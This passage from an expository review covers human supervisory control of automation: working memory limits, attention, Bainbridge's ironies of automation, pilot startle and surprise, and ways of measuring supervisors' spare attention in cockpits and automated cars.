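# Human supervisors' attention and working memory when automation suddenly fails

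## The supervisor's job and the limits of working memory and attention

Many machines now run a process while a person sets the goals, checks on progress and serves as the backup, an arrangement called supervisory control. Examples include an autopilot flying an airliner, a control system running a chemical plant and a driver-assistance system steering a car. Much of the research on supervisory control concerns the moment when the automation stops doing its job and a person who has had little to do for a long time must suddenly do a great deal. How well the person handles this depends partly on how much attention and working memory they can bring to it.

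*Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, defines automation broadly as a device or system doing on its own what a human used to do.

### What a supervisor does

The term "supervisory control" comes from the office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarise the results for the manager. In this analogy, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) replace the staff with a computer. Their *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, describes the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in while the doors are closing and presses the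 button to open them.

In a fuller example, a controller clears an airliner to descend to 10,000 feet. One of the pilots dials 10,000 into a panel, and the autopilot flies the descent and should level the aircraft off at that height. Meanwhile the crew prepare for the landing, talk to the controller and glance at the altimeter now and then. If the autopilot does not level off and the aircraft keeps descending at 2,000 feet per minute, after thirty seconds it will be 1,000 feet too low, which is a usual vertical gap between aircraft.

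Designers keep a human supervisor because they cannot foresee everything. Sheridan and Hennessy reported the belief, current in 1984, that a human supervisor copes far better than a computer with non-routine circumstances, in part because engineers could not write down equations and criteria for such circumstances. In the nuclear plants of the time, emergency cooling started automatically in an extreme fault, but operators had to take the follow-up actions, and they managed less threatening failures entirely themselves. Modern cockpits divide the work in much the same way. Landman (2019), in *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, points out that the situations left to the pilot, which automation cannot handle, are typically unforeseen and complex, and that they call for quick judgement.

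### From noticing to acting

The pilot in the example has to notice that the aircraft is still descending, understand why, choose a response and carry it out. In *Automation*, a short statement on the field, Sheridan lists the second step, diagnosing the problem, as a separate part of the supervisor's work, between monitoring and intervening.

The steps place different demands on attention and on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for the task at hand. Noticing takes mostly attention, since somebody has to be looking at the altimeter, although the pilot must also remember which height to compare the reading with. Understanding puts a heavy load on working memory. The pilot has to keep the cleared height, the present height and the rate of descent in mind while checking what the autopilot is set to do, and then test each explanation (a wrong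 number on the panel, a setting that has dropped out, a fault) against all of them. Choosing also uses working memory, because the pilot must hold two options and their likely results in mind to compare them. Acting requires the least, provided the movement is a practised one, such as switching off the autopilot and raising the nose. A long procedure for an unfamiliar fault requires more, since the pilot must also keep track of what has been done and what remains.

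### How much a person can hold in mind

The best-known figure for this kind of memory comes from the psychologist George Miller, who observed in 1956 that people can repeat back about seven items after one hearing. The number changes surprisingly little with the material, from around nine for binary digits to around five for one-syllable English words. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed later evidence and argued for a limit of about four, with population averages between three and five.

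The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different test conditions. In an ordinary memory test, people can raise their scores by silently repeating the items or by grouping them into chunks, as they do with the digits of a telephone number. Cowan wanted to measure capacity without these strategies, so he looked for conditions that hinder them, such as having people repeat a single word aloud while the list is presented. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a supervisor in an emergency, since a pilot who is talking to a controller, for example, has little chance to rehearse anything silently. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, a paper on working memory capacity, describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who were kept from rehearsing silently recalled about three chunks, however long the list was.

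A supervisor may be able to hold fewer than even four items in working memory. Cowan excluded tasks in which people must keep updating what they hold, such as comparing each item in a stream with the one three places back, because the updating may take up storage. Those tasks are difficult even when only three items matter. Following a set of changing instrument readings seems closer to those tasks than to reciting a list.

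Not all researchers accept a single number for working memory capacity. Cowan names seven opposing views, among them that the store is limited by time rather than by number of items, and that different kinds of material have separate limits. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (2019) gathers findings that the count varies with the material: around eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes. The dispute matters less for the cockpit or the control room than for memory theory, because the store is not large on any of these estimates.

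What counts as one item matters more. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with whatever else the person has in mind. Someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters "fbicbsibmirs" has only four items to remember instead of twelve, few enough to fit in working memory.

A chunk holds more for an expert than for a novice. Miller's example is a person learning telegraph code, who at first hears each short and long sound separately, then hears letters, then words, then whole phrases. The number of chunks hardly changes, but each carries far more of the message. Similarly, a student pilot may hold speed, height, rate of descent, flap setting and wheel position as five separate facts, while an experienced captain holds the single fact of whether the approach is normal.

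Recoding gives its full benefit only after long practice. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to recode strings of binary digits into shorter strings of ordinary digits. After five or ten minutes of study they could recall more than before, but less than expected from the arithmetic. Miller explained that the translation has to be almost automatic, or the person loses part of the next group while still working on the last one. A half-learned skill can therefore use up capacity that would be free if the skill were fully learned. Smith then drilled himself at length and reached about forty binary digits in a row.

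Practice does not increase working memory capacity in general. Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* describes a man who could repeat up to eighty digits in order but, like everybody else, only about seven words from a list. Experts form large chunks from familiar material, and a failure that nobody has seen before may contain little of it.

### Attention, situation awareness and being out of the loop

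What enters working memory depends on attention, and the two may share a limit. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024), researchers increasingly agree that a limited supply of attention keeps working memory small, but they still disagree about how to define and measure that supply.

Psychologists distinguish several uses of attention. Selective attention is picking out one source of information and ignoring the others, as when the pilot reads the altimeter among dozens of displays. Sustained attention, or vigilance, is watching for a rare event over a long period. Divided attention is dealing with two things at once, such as the altimeter and the controller's voice. A supervisor needs sustained attention for hours and then, within seconds of a failure, selective and divided attention. Spare capacity is the attention and working memory that a supervisor is not already using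 and could give to an intervention.

Free capacity is of little use to a supervisor who doesn't know what is going on. The standard term for this knowledge is situation awareness, and the standard account, Endsley's (1995) *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, divides it into three levels. The first is perceiving what is happening (the altimeter reads 9,800 feet and is falling), the second is understanding it (the autopilot has missed the level-off), and the third is projecting what will happen next (in less than half a minute the aircraft may be too close to the one below). A pilot can have the first level without the second, and read the altimeter without understanding what is wrong. Endsley treats attention and working memory as critical limits on how much situation awareness a person can build up.

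A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer follow the process closely enough to take over promptly. This can happen even to someone who checks the displays conscientiously, because they may know only that everything has looked normal, not which of the machine's actions produced the present state. Landman adds that the rarity of dangerous events can make intervention harder, since pilots may grow complacent and lose some of their skill at manual flying.

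How far this goes depends partly on the degree of automation, or how much of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide that work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each function to any degree, from not at all to completely. A chime that sounds as the aircraft nears its cleared height automates some of the sensing and analysis but leaves the flying to the pilot, whose hands are therefore on the controls when something goes wrong. An autopilot that levels off by itself takes over the action as well.

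### Silent failures and short deadlines

Automation can fail with an alarm or without one. Sheridan and Hennessy recognized that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything in a complex system, and concluded that the system should ideally alert the person to conditions that need attention, including failures. A failure that triggers such an alert is called an announced failure. For example, an automated car may issue a takeover request telling its driver to resume control, so the driver at least knows that it is time to take over. A silent failure triggers no alarm or message, as when the autopilot flies on through 10,000 feet without a sound.

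After an alarm, the supervisor may know that something has failed but often still has to find out what. After a silent failure, the supervisor also has to notice the problem, and time passes before that happens. If the pilot in the example looks up twenty seconds after the missed level-off, ten of the thirty seconds remain to understand the problem, choose a response and act.

The time available to respond varies widely. A slow fuel leak may leave a crew many minutes, enough to consult a written procedure, discuss the problem and correct a first mistake, while a car drifting out of its lane on a bend leaves the driver a second or two. Landman notes that when airliners go out of control in flight, the pilots usually have some time to respond once they are aware of the problem. Findings about drivers who have only a few seconds may not apply to such crews, or vice versa.

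### Surprise and startle

Pilots often use "surprise" and "startle" interchangeably, but Landman distinguishes them because they have different causes and effects. Startle is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus, in which the eyes blink, the face and neck muscles contract, and the person stops what they were doing. The first measurable signs appear within 10 to 20 milliseconds. If the threat turns out to be real, stress follows, making it harder to stick to a plan and easier for loud or bright things to draw attention.

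Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, explain it through frames, the mental structures people use to interpret a situation and select a response. A surprised pilot has to adjust or replace the frame, which is slow and takes deliberate thought that stress disrupts.

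Startle and surprise can each occur alone. Lightning startles a pilot flying through a thunderstorm but hardly surprises them. An automation surprise such as the missed level-off, in which an automated system does something its user did not expect, may involve no noise or jolt. An autopilot that abruptly shuts off can both startle and surprise a pilot, according to Inside Science.

Researchers still dispute whether startle or surprise does more harm, and the answer affects how pilots should train. If startle is the main problem, pilots might practise relaxing or get used to sudden shocks. If surprise is, they need practice in making sense of events that seem inexplicable. Landman's project began under a title about inducing startle but shifted towards surprise. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues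 (2026) expected startle to hamper thinking by pulling attention towards the threat, and surprise to hamper it by loading working memory with the effort to explain what happened. In their simulator, however, only startle was associated with significantly slower processing.

### What decides whether a person can step in

It is not obvious how much capacity a supervisor has left when the automation fails, even if the supervisor had nothing to do beforehand. After a quiet hour, a pilot may have plenty of free working memory but lack the situation awareness needed to use it.

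A rehearsed procedure is a fixed sequence of actions practised for a known kind of emergency. Once learned well enough, it can work as a single chunk, which reduces the load on working memory during the emergency. But the supervisor must first recognise which kind of emergency it is, and if it differs from the drill, the sequence they carry out almost automatically may be the wrong one.

Surprise and opacity add to the supervisor's burden. Transparency is the extent to which a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that automated systems built in layers tend to obscure what happens on the other layers, which is efficient in normal operation but makes it very difficult to judge the system's state when something goes wrong. The supervisor then has to use part of a very limited working memory to work out what the system is doing, which leaves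 less for deciding how to respond.

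## Theories of why stepping in is hard

Much of the later thinking about supervisors and failing automation goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about process plants. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder, the opposite of what designers expect. Her argument rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

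### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which Bainbridge called an arbitrary collection of tasks, and often has little support for doing them. In practice the machine does the easy, routine work. The operator has to watch the machine and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She called the task humanly impossible, which probably overstates it, since people in such experiments miss more signals over time but not all of them. She proposed an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because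 people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, for example, the controller will hold the level steady by gradually opening the inlet valve, and the operator won't see the level fall until the valve is fully open.

Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state. Operators get all three from running the process themselves. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. They also have trouble telling whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge fades too, because people quickly recall only what they use often.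 Bainbridge reported a concern that plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Bainbridge called the operator's up-to-date picture of the process "working storage". It is closer to situation awareness than to the small store that psychologists measure with lists of digits, since it consists of predictions and decisions about the process rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information to go on.

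The last premise is that takeovers happen when something is already wrong. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier one. Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. Training is the obvious remedy, and she pointed out that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most of it because they get the least practice.

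The argument applies less well to automation that fails often, because, as Bainbridge accepted, operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience. She also cited studies in which automation helped. In one, by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft reported more planning when the autopilot was on, presumably because they did not have to fly as well. But the autopilot itself was still working, and automation that frees a person to deal with another failure can still leave them poorly prepared to deal with its own.

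In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to the other standard remedies of training, procedures and design. They suggest that these too can worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

### Whether a quiet hour leaves capacity free

If attention is a fixed pool from which each task takes a share, an idle operator should have plenty to spare. Designers often reason this way. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, describes a system that keeps automation low during routine work and raises it when the operator gets busy, to free cognitive resources for the critical parts of the task. This design assumes that the operator can use the freed attention for other things.

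Young and Stanton (2002) proposed malleable attentional resources theory, in which attentional capacity shrinks when workload falls. They argue that this shrinkage causes the poor performance of people who have too little to do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fully engaged driver has 10 units of attention, watching the automation takes 2 and an emergency takeover takes 8. If the pool of attention is fixed, the driver can take over while still watching the automation. If the pool has shrunk to 5 during a quiet half hour, the driver is 3 units short for a takeover they could have managed earlier in the day.

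On the fixed-pool account, an idle supervisor has more spare capacity than a busy one when automation fails. Any slowness must come from something else, such as missing information or a rusty skill, and a display that quickly shows the supervisor what is happening should remove much of it. On the malleable account, the idle supervisor starts with less capacity and will be slow even with perfect information. How much this difference matters depends on how fast capacity recovers. If it recovers within a second, the two accounts hardly differ for a driver who has ten seconds to respond, but a recovery time of a minute could decide the outcome.

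A slow takeover after a quiet spell does not prove that the supervisor's pool of attention has shrunk, because people with little to do are usually out of the loop as well. Low arousal could also slow them down without shrinking the pool.

### Familiar and unfamiliar failures

How much capacity a takeover requires depends on whether the person has met the problem before. Jens Rasmussen, who worked at Denmark's Risø laboratory, wanted to predict what people would do in rare accidents. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, published in the same year as Bainbridge's paper, distinguished three levels of human performance.

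Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle, and people generally cannot explain how they do it. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure, which they can usually describe. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no known rule fits. The person has to set a goal explicitly, use a mental model of the system to predict what different actions would do, and test plans by trying them or thinking them through.

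The load on working memory rises from skilled movement to rule-following to knowledge-based reasoning. Skilled movement uses almost no working memory. To follow a rule, a person must recognize the situation correctly and keep some track of which steps are done. Knowledge-based reasoning requires the person to hold in mind the goal, the relevant part of their mental model and at least one candidate plan, which may already fill a working memory of three or four items. Automation also tends to leave this kind of reasoning to people.

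People do not always notice that they have run out of rules. Rasmussen used the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to show how hard it is to stop searching for a rule that does not exist. One operator told Congress that he had taken a high reading in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, to mean that there was too much water. He was relying on the emergency procedures, which covered the faults the designers had anticipated. Another described the crew trying to work out which of several procedures applied, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

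Bainbridge observed that the level at which a person works depends on both their expertise and how uncertain the environment is. The same person may therefore do the same task by reflex one day and by deliberate reasoning another.

Rasmussen's levels explain less about how a person corrects a wrong understanding. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues addressed this in their data-frame theory. *Data-Frame Theory*, a page on Klein's website, describes sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. What people notice suggests a frame, and the frame then guides what they look for next.

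Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, list six things people do with frames. A pilot whose autopilot has flown through its cleared height might do any of them:

- elaborate the frame, by supposing that the autopilot is levelling off a little late
- question it, by wondering whether the autopilot is set to level off at all
- preserve it, by explaining the altimeter reading away
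- compare it with a rival, such as a wrong number on the panel
- seek a frame, when none seems to fit
- reframe, by accepting that the autopilot is not going to level off

The report's first experiment involved twelve army specialists in information operations, six experts and six novices. They read strings of 11 to 17 situation reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia and commented on what was happening. Some of the reports were irrelevant, but all the participants looked for connections even among those. From the project as a whole, Sieck and colleagues concluded that experts try to understand a situation before deciding what to do, and ask better questions about evidence that does not fit. They also found that even most experts rely on fragments of cause and effect and rules of thumb rather than a complete mental model of a complex system. Because the samples were small and the sessions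 lasted two hours, the work is better evidence of what sensemaking consists of than of how well people do it in ten seconds.

### From surprise to action

Landman, Groen and colleagues applied the idea of frames to pilots in their 2017 model of startle and surprise, which Landman reprints in slightly simpler form. In the model, the pilot perceives something, appraises it and acts, and the action produces new things to perceive. The active frame influences every step. Appraisal can be fast and almost automatic, or slow and effortful.

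Two thresholds in the model delay a change of frame. A pilot feels surprised only when a mismatch is large enough, so people miss faint signs of an event they consider unlikely. Even a surprised pilot tends to avoid concluding that the whole frame is wrong, perhaps to save effort.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues led pilots in a simulator to expect an exercise on sensory illusions, in which they would climb and pay attention to how the aircraft seemed to pitch. Just before the climb, while the pilot was looking down to give a motion-sickness rating, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. The aircraft then stalled, losing lift because its wings met the air at too steep an angle.

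In terms of the model, the event unfolds roughly as follows.

1. **Mismatch.** The pilot's active frame is that an illusion is coming. It is a bad frame to have in a stall, because it offers a ready explanation for any strange sensation of pitch, and the pilot may dismiss the first signs. The stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, is harder to explain away.
2. **Stress.** The rattling may startle the pilot. Surprise can add to the stress, because the demands have suddenly risen just as the pilot realises that they do not understand the situation.
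3. **Change of frame.** The pilot has to decide whether they misperceived something, whether this is an odd version of the planned exercise, or whether it is something else altogether. Until a new frame is in place, the speed, the nose angle and the shaking are separate facts, and each takes up room in working memory. Once the pilot thinks "stall", they become one chunk, and the recovery procedure comes with it.
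4. **Action.** The pilot disconnects the autopilot and automatic throttle, lowers the nose, and then levels the wings and adjusts the thrust. If the shaking stops, the new frame gains support.

A pilot who expects the stall can do most of this sensemaking in advance, and Landman and colleagues found that surprised pilots had more difficulty following the procedure. The third step can also go wrong if the pilot settles on another unsuitable frame or loses the old one without finding a replacement. According to the model, a pilot without a frame reacts to one reading at a time and no longer anticipates what will happen.

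The model uses attentional control theory to explain why stress is so harmful at the third step. Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues (2007), in *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance*, distinguish a goal-directed attention system, which follows the person's plans, from a stimulus-driven one, which responds to whatever stands out. Anxiety weakens the goal-directed system and gives the stimulus-driven one more influence, particularly when something looks threatening. It does this by impairing inhibition, the ability to ignore distractions, and shifting, the ability to move attention between tasks. A pilot needs both to change frames, to stop attending to the loudest alarm and to move between rival explanations.

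The theory also separates efficiency from effectiveness. Anxious people often do a task as well as others but need more time or effort. *Anxiety, Inhibition, Efficiency, and Effectiveness* reports two experiments in which people had to look away from a cue that appeared to one side. Highly anxious participants took longer to make a correct eye movement, especially when the cue was threatening, but made no more errors. Anxiety made no difference when participants had to look towards the cue. During an aircraft stall, a correct response may come too late if it is delayed.

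Applying the theory to emergencies is reasonable, but it stretches the theory beyond its original purpose. *A neurocognitive account of attentional control theory* (Eysenck, Moser and colleagues, 2023) states that the theory was meant to explain the effects of trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to be anxious, rather than those of a sudden fright. The pilots in the stall experiment scored 29.0 for trait anxiety, well below the norm of 36.7. The theory's original evidence cannot show how far people like them lose control of attention under acute stress.

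### The time budget

All of these theories describe ways of losing time, and an intervention succeeds only if

detection + understanding + choice + action ≤ time available.

Poor vigilance slows detection. Missing working storage and an unsuitable frame slow understanding. Knowledge-based reasoning slows both understanding and choice, and faded manual skill slows action. Reduced attentional capacity could slow every step. The steps also affect one another. A pilot who jumps to the wrong explanation gets through understanding quickly, acts, and then has to start again with less time left.

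Bainbridge argued that the response to a failure should depend on the time available. If the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is feasible. With less time, operators may be able to "buy time" with a response they have practised until it is automatic, provided the training covers every category of failure. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

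Average response time is the wrong test of whether people can take over in time, because many can mithe deadline even when the average meets it. In an invented example, drivers have 8 seconds to take back control, and their total response times have a median of 4 seconds. The times are assumed to follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is 0.5. The deadline is then (ln 8 − ln 4) / 0.5 = 1.39 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, and about 8% of drivers miss it. If the median rises to 6 seconds, the deadline is only 0.58 standard deviations above it, and about 28% miss it.

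The slower group's mean response time is 6.8 seconds, but more than a quarter of its drivers miss the 8-second deadline. With the same spread, the median would have to be about 2.5 seconds to bring failures down to 1%.

The spread of response times matters as much as the median. If the median stays at 4 seconds but the logarithmic standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, failures rise from 8% to about 19%. Surprise may well have this effect, delaying most people slightly and a few for much longer. When Landman misled non-pilots about which way their aircraft was banked, a few took a very long time to correct a first wrong input. Such people are the ones who crash, but a study that reports only average response times would largely hide them.

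### Telling the theories apart

An experiment to test whether attentional capacity is fixed or malleable would have to give all participants the same information. One group could have a quiet half hour and another a busy one, with both getting a full briefing on the state of the system just before the failure. Right after the failure, both could do a short task unrelated to the system. If capacity is fixed, the quiet group should do at least as well as the busy one. If capacity shrinks, the quiet group should do worse at first and then catch up, and the time it takes to catch up would show how fast capacity recovers.

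Manual skill fades over weeks or months of disuse, whereas a shrunken pool of attention would appear within a single shift, even in someone who practised that morning. Ten minutes of demanding work before the failure should restore attention but would do little for a faded skill.

A supervisor with the wrong frame, or understanding of the situation, may act promptly and competently on a problem that does not exist, whereas one who is short of mental capacity should be slow or leave out steps. The clearest way to test this difference is to give people the same event at the same workload and change only what they expect.

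Data-frame theory makes another testable prediction. According to a second-hand account by a reader discussing Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, Klein and colleagues claim that people who try to keep an open mind do worse in natural settings than experts who commit early to a frame and test it. If the claim holds under time pressure, telling a surprised supervisor to postpone judgement would be bad advice.

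Chen and colleagues found that only startle was associated with slower processing, by 49 milliseconds for each extra point on a five-point scale. This fits poorly with the idea that surprise fills working memory, though they suggest that their surprising events may have been too simple to require much reframing. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites a count of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013 in which surprise was more common than startle (902 reports against 134), but such counts don't measure which does more harm. A fairer test of the idea would use a silent failure that startles nobody and takes supervisors a minute to explain, and would measure their spare capacity throughout that minute.

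## Measuring the attention supervisors have to spare

Researchers cannot observe a supervisor's spare attention directly, so they infer it by giving the supervisor a second task, measuring the brain's response to sounds, tracking the eyes and heart, or asking the supervisor. All four methods are harder to interpret when the supervisor is watching a machine do the work than when the supervisor is busy.

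### Secondary tasks

Researchers use a secondary task to estimate how much attention the main task leaves spare. For example, a driver may also have to press a button whenever a small light comes on. The driver gives driving the attention it needs first, so slow or missed presses suggest that little is left. Researchers record response times and misses, and compare them with the same person's results when the button is the only task. A common version for drivers is the Detection Response Task, in which a light or vibration comes on every few seconds.

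In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) used this task and heart measurements with 71 drivers in four partially automated cars on real roads. They found no difference between manual and partially automated driving. This is evidence against the idea that partial automation frees a lot of attention, at least while the driver still has to watch the road.

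The subtraction only works if people keep doing the main task as well as before. Researchers can check this in manual driving because a driver who neglects the steering drifts out of the lane. But until something fails, a driver who neglects to monitor the automation looks the same as one who monitors it carefully. People may therefore be giving the button attention that should have gone to the automation. Responding to the button may also wake up a bored person, which would distort the measurement if capacity shrinks during quiet spells, as Young and Stanton argue.

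### Brain responses to sounds

An unexpected sound normally draws some attention whether or not the person wants to listen. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's response, called an event-related potential, as a change of a few microvolts (millionths of a volt) within half a second of the sound. The response tends to be smaller when the person is absorbed in another activity. The person does not have to do anything, so the measurement adds little to their workload.

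*Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving* (van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) compared manual with automated driving in 18 students with driving licences. In blocks of about five minutes, the students looked at a still picture of a road, drove in a desktop simulator, or watched a recorded drive meant to pass for automated driving. A sound played every 2.34 seconds. Four-fifths of the sounds were the same tone, a tenth were a slightly higher tone, and a tenth were one-off noises such as a bark or a cough.

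The researchers measured the frontal P3, a swing in voltage about a third of a second after a surprising sound. One view is that it reflects the brain interrupting its current activity to deal with something new. One-off noises produced a response of 10.3 microvolts with a still picture of the road, 7.8 in the automated car and 6.2 in manual driving. The response was about a quarter weaker in the automated car than with the still picture, even though people in the car only had to watch.

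Half the students also had to press a button for the higher tone. Their responses to the barks and coughs, which they could ignore, averaged 9.6 microvolts, compared with 6.6 for the other students. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that listening for one sound may give all sounds a higher priority, or that the extra task may relieve the effects of having too little to do. On either explanation, a secondary task that uses sounds produces some of the attention it is meant to measure.

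The button presses took 545 milliseconds on average with the still picture, 551 in the automated car and 594 in manual driving. These differences were not statistically significant, but only nine people pressed the button, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference.

Drivers of automated cars also do other things. According to *The effect of cognitive load on auditory susceptibility* (2021), an additional task during automated driving reduced the frontal P3, but the task's difficulty made no difference. The frontal P3 may therefore indicate that a person is occupied, but not how heavily.

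Researchers also have to average the response over many sounds, so the result describes someone's attention over several minutes, but an intervention depends on their attention at the moment the automation fails.

### Missed alarms

People sometimes fail to notice an audible sound because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), Dehais, Causse and colleagues had 28 general aviation pilots make two simulated landings, each with an alarm. One landing also had windshear, a sudden change in the wind. All the pilots noticed the alarm when there was no windshear, but 11 did not report it or react appropriately when there was. Only three of those 11 had flown the landing without windshear first, so having recently heard the alarm seems to have helped.

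A single alarm per landing yields little data, so in later experiments pilots heard tones throughout the flight and had to respond to the rarer ones. In *Auditory alarm misperception in the cockpit*, Dehais, Roy and colleagues (2016) tested one 24-year-old pilot this way, with 70 target tones in each of three eight-minute scenarios. He missed none while the autopilot held the aircraft level, more than a third during a night landing by hand, and more than half when the landing also involved an engine fire, smoke in the cockpit and no visibility.

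Larger groups missed alarms at similar rates. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, thirteen pilots missed 57.7% of the alarms in the difficult scenario. In *Benchmarking cEEGrid and Solid Gel-Based Electrodes to Classify Inattentional Deafness* (Somon, Giebeler and colleagues, 2022), ten pilots flying approaches by hand missed 34.7%.

The pilots were flying, often in difficult conditions, and the one pilot who only had to listen while the autopilot flew heard every alarm. These rates therefore don't measure the share of alarms that an idle supervisor misses. They apply better to the period after a takeover, when a pilot who has just taken over from a failed autopilot may miss the next alarm.

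The thirteen pilots probably did not miss alarms only because they heard them and decided to ignore them. In the recordings, the brain's response to missed alarms was already weaker about 100 milliseconds after the sound. The pilots' working memory span, measured beforehand, did not predict how many alarms they missed, but a measure of how strongly vision dominated hearing did. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a role for working memory, but this result is a reason not to treat missed tones as a measure of it.

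### Mind wandering

A supervisor with spare attention may be using it to think about something unrelated to the task. Researchers check for this by interrupting people every few minutes and asking what they were just thinking about. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which people's minds wandered between 24% and 60% of the time, depending on the study.

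People hope that automation frees pilots to think ahead. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in flight*, put 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, let them choose between two levels of automation on an arrival into New York, and asked each pilot eight times what they were thinking about. Thoughts about the immediate task made up 50% of answers at the lower level and 27% at the higher, while thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning, rose from 29% to 56%. Thoughts unrelated to the flight hardly changed (21% at the lower level and 18% at the higher). They varied more with performance, making up 21% of answers when the pilot was meeting the required heights and speeds and 7% when the pilot was missing them. The pilots chose the higher level most of the time, so the figures for the lower level rest on only 24 answers.

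The pilot who monitors while a colleague flies has a job closer to pure supervision. *Vigilance impossible* (2015) studied 16 pilots in this role, who had to call out as the aircraft approached each assigned height. The pilots missed 25% of the callouts and reported unrelated thoughts 36% of the time. The role itself seemed to matter. With the highest level of automation on, pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 41% of answers when monitoring and 21% when nominally flying, although the automation did most of the work in both cases.

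Mind-wandering did not always go with missed callouts. During the arrival, when callouts came one after another, pilots made 91% of the callouts that came before a report of on-task thinking and 68% of those before a report of off-task thinking. During the approach, which had more gaps between callouts, the pattern reversed, to 70% and 92% respectively. Casner and Schooler think the pilots were fitting their daydreams into the gaps. Some of the groups were small (one had 13 callouts), but other work clearly interfered with callouts more than daydreaming did. Pilots made only 42% of the callouts that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, against 82% when they were just monitoring.

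If trusting automation makes people less attentive, their minds should wander more when the automation is more reliable. To test this, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, asked 16 volunteers to supervise a simulated drone whose autopilot steered around obstacles. Each person did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of encounters in one session and 7% in the other. People trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9 for the less reliable one, but their minds wandered about as often with both. None of the volunteers had used the system before, and overtrust may take far longer than an hour to develop.

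Unrelated thoughts rose from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes of a session to 47% in the last ten. Other studies don't show such a steady rise. Casner and Schooler found none in flights averaging 16.5 minutes, and in *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, a later experiment by Gouraud's group, the rate was mostly stable apart from a higher middle block. Experience may explain part of the difference, since novices have to learn how seldom they need to step in, while airline pilots already know and can start daydreaming at once.

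Gouraud's volunteers caught 87% of the unreliable autopilot's errors and 92% of the reliable one's, even though their minds wandered so often. (These two figures are swapped in the paper, as is clear from the number of errors in each condition.) The volunteers had help finding the failures, because an orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone got too close.

Asking people what they are thinking about may bring their wandering attention back to the task, and in Casner and Schooler's experiment it may have reminded pilots of the next callout. The answers also depend on people noticing where their thoughts were and reporting them honestly.

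### Eyes, hearts and ratings

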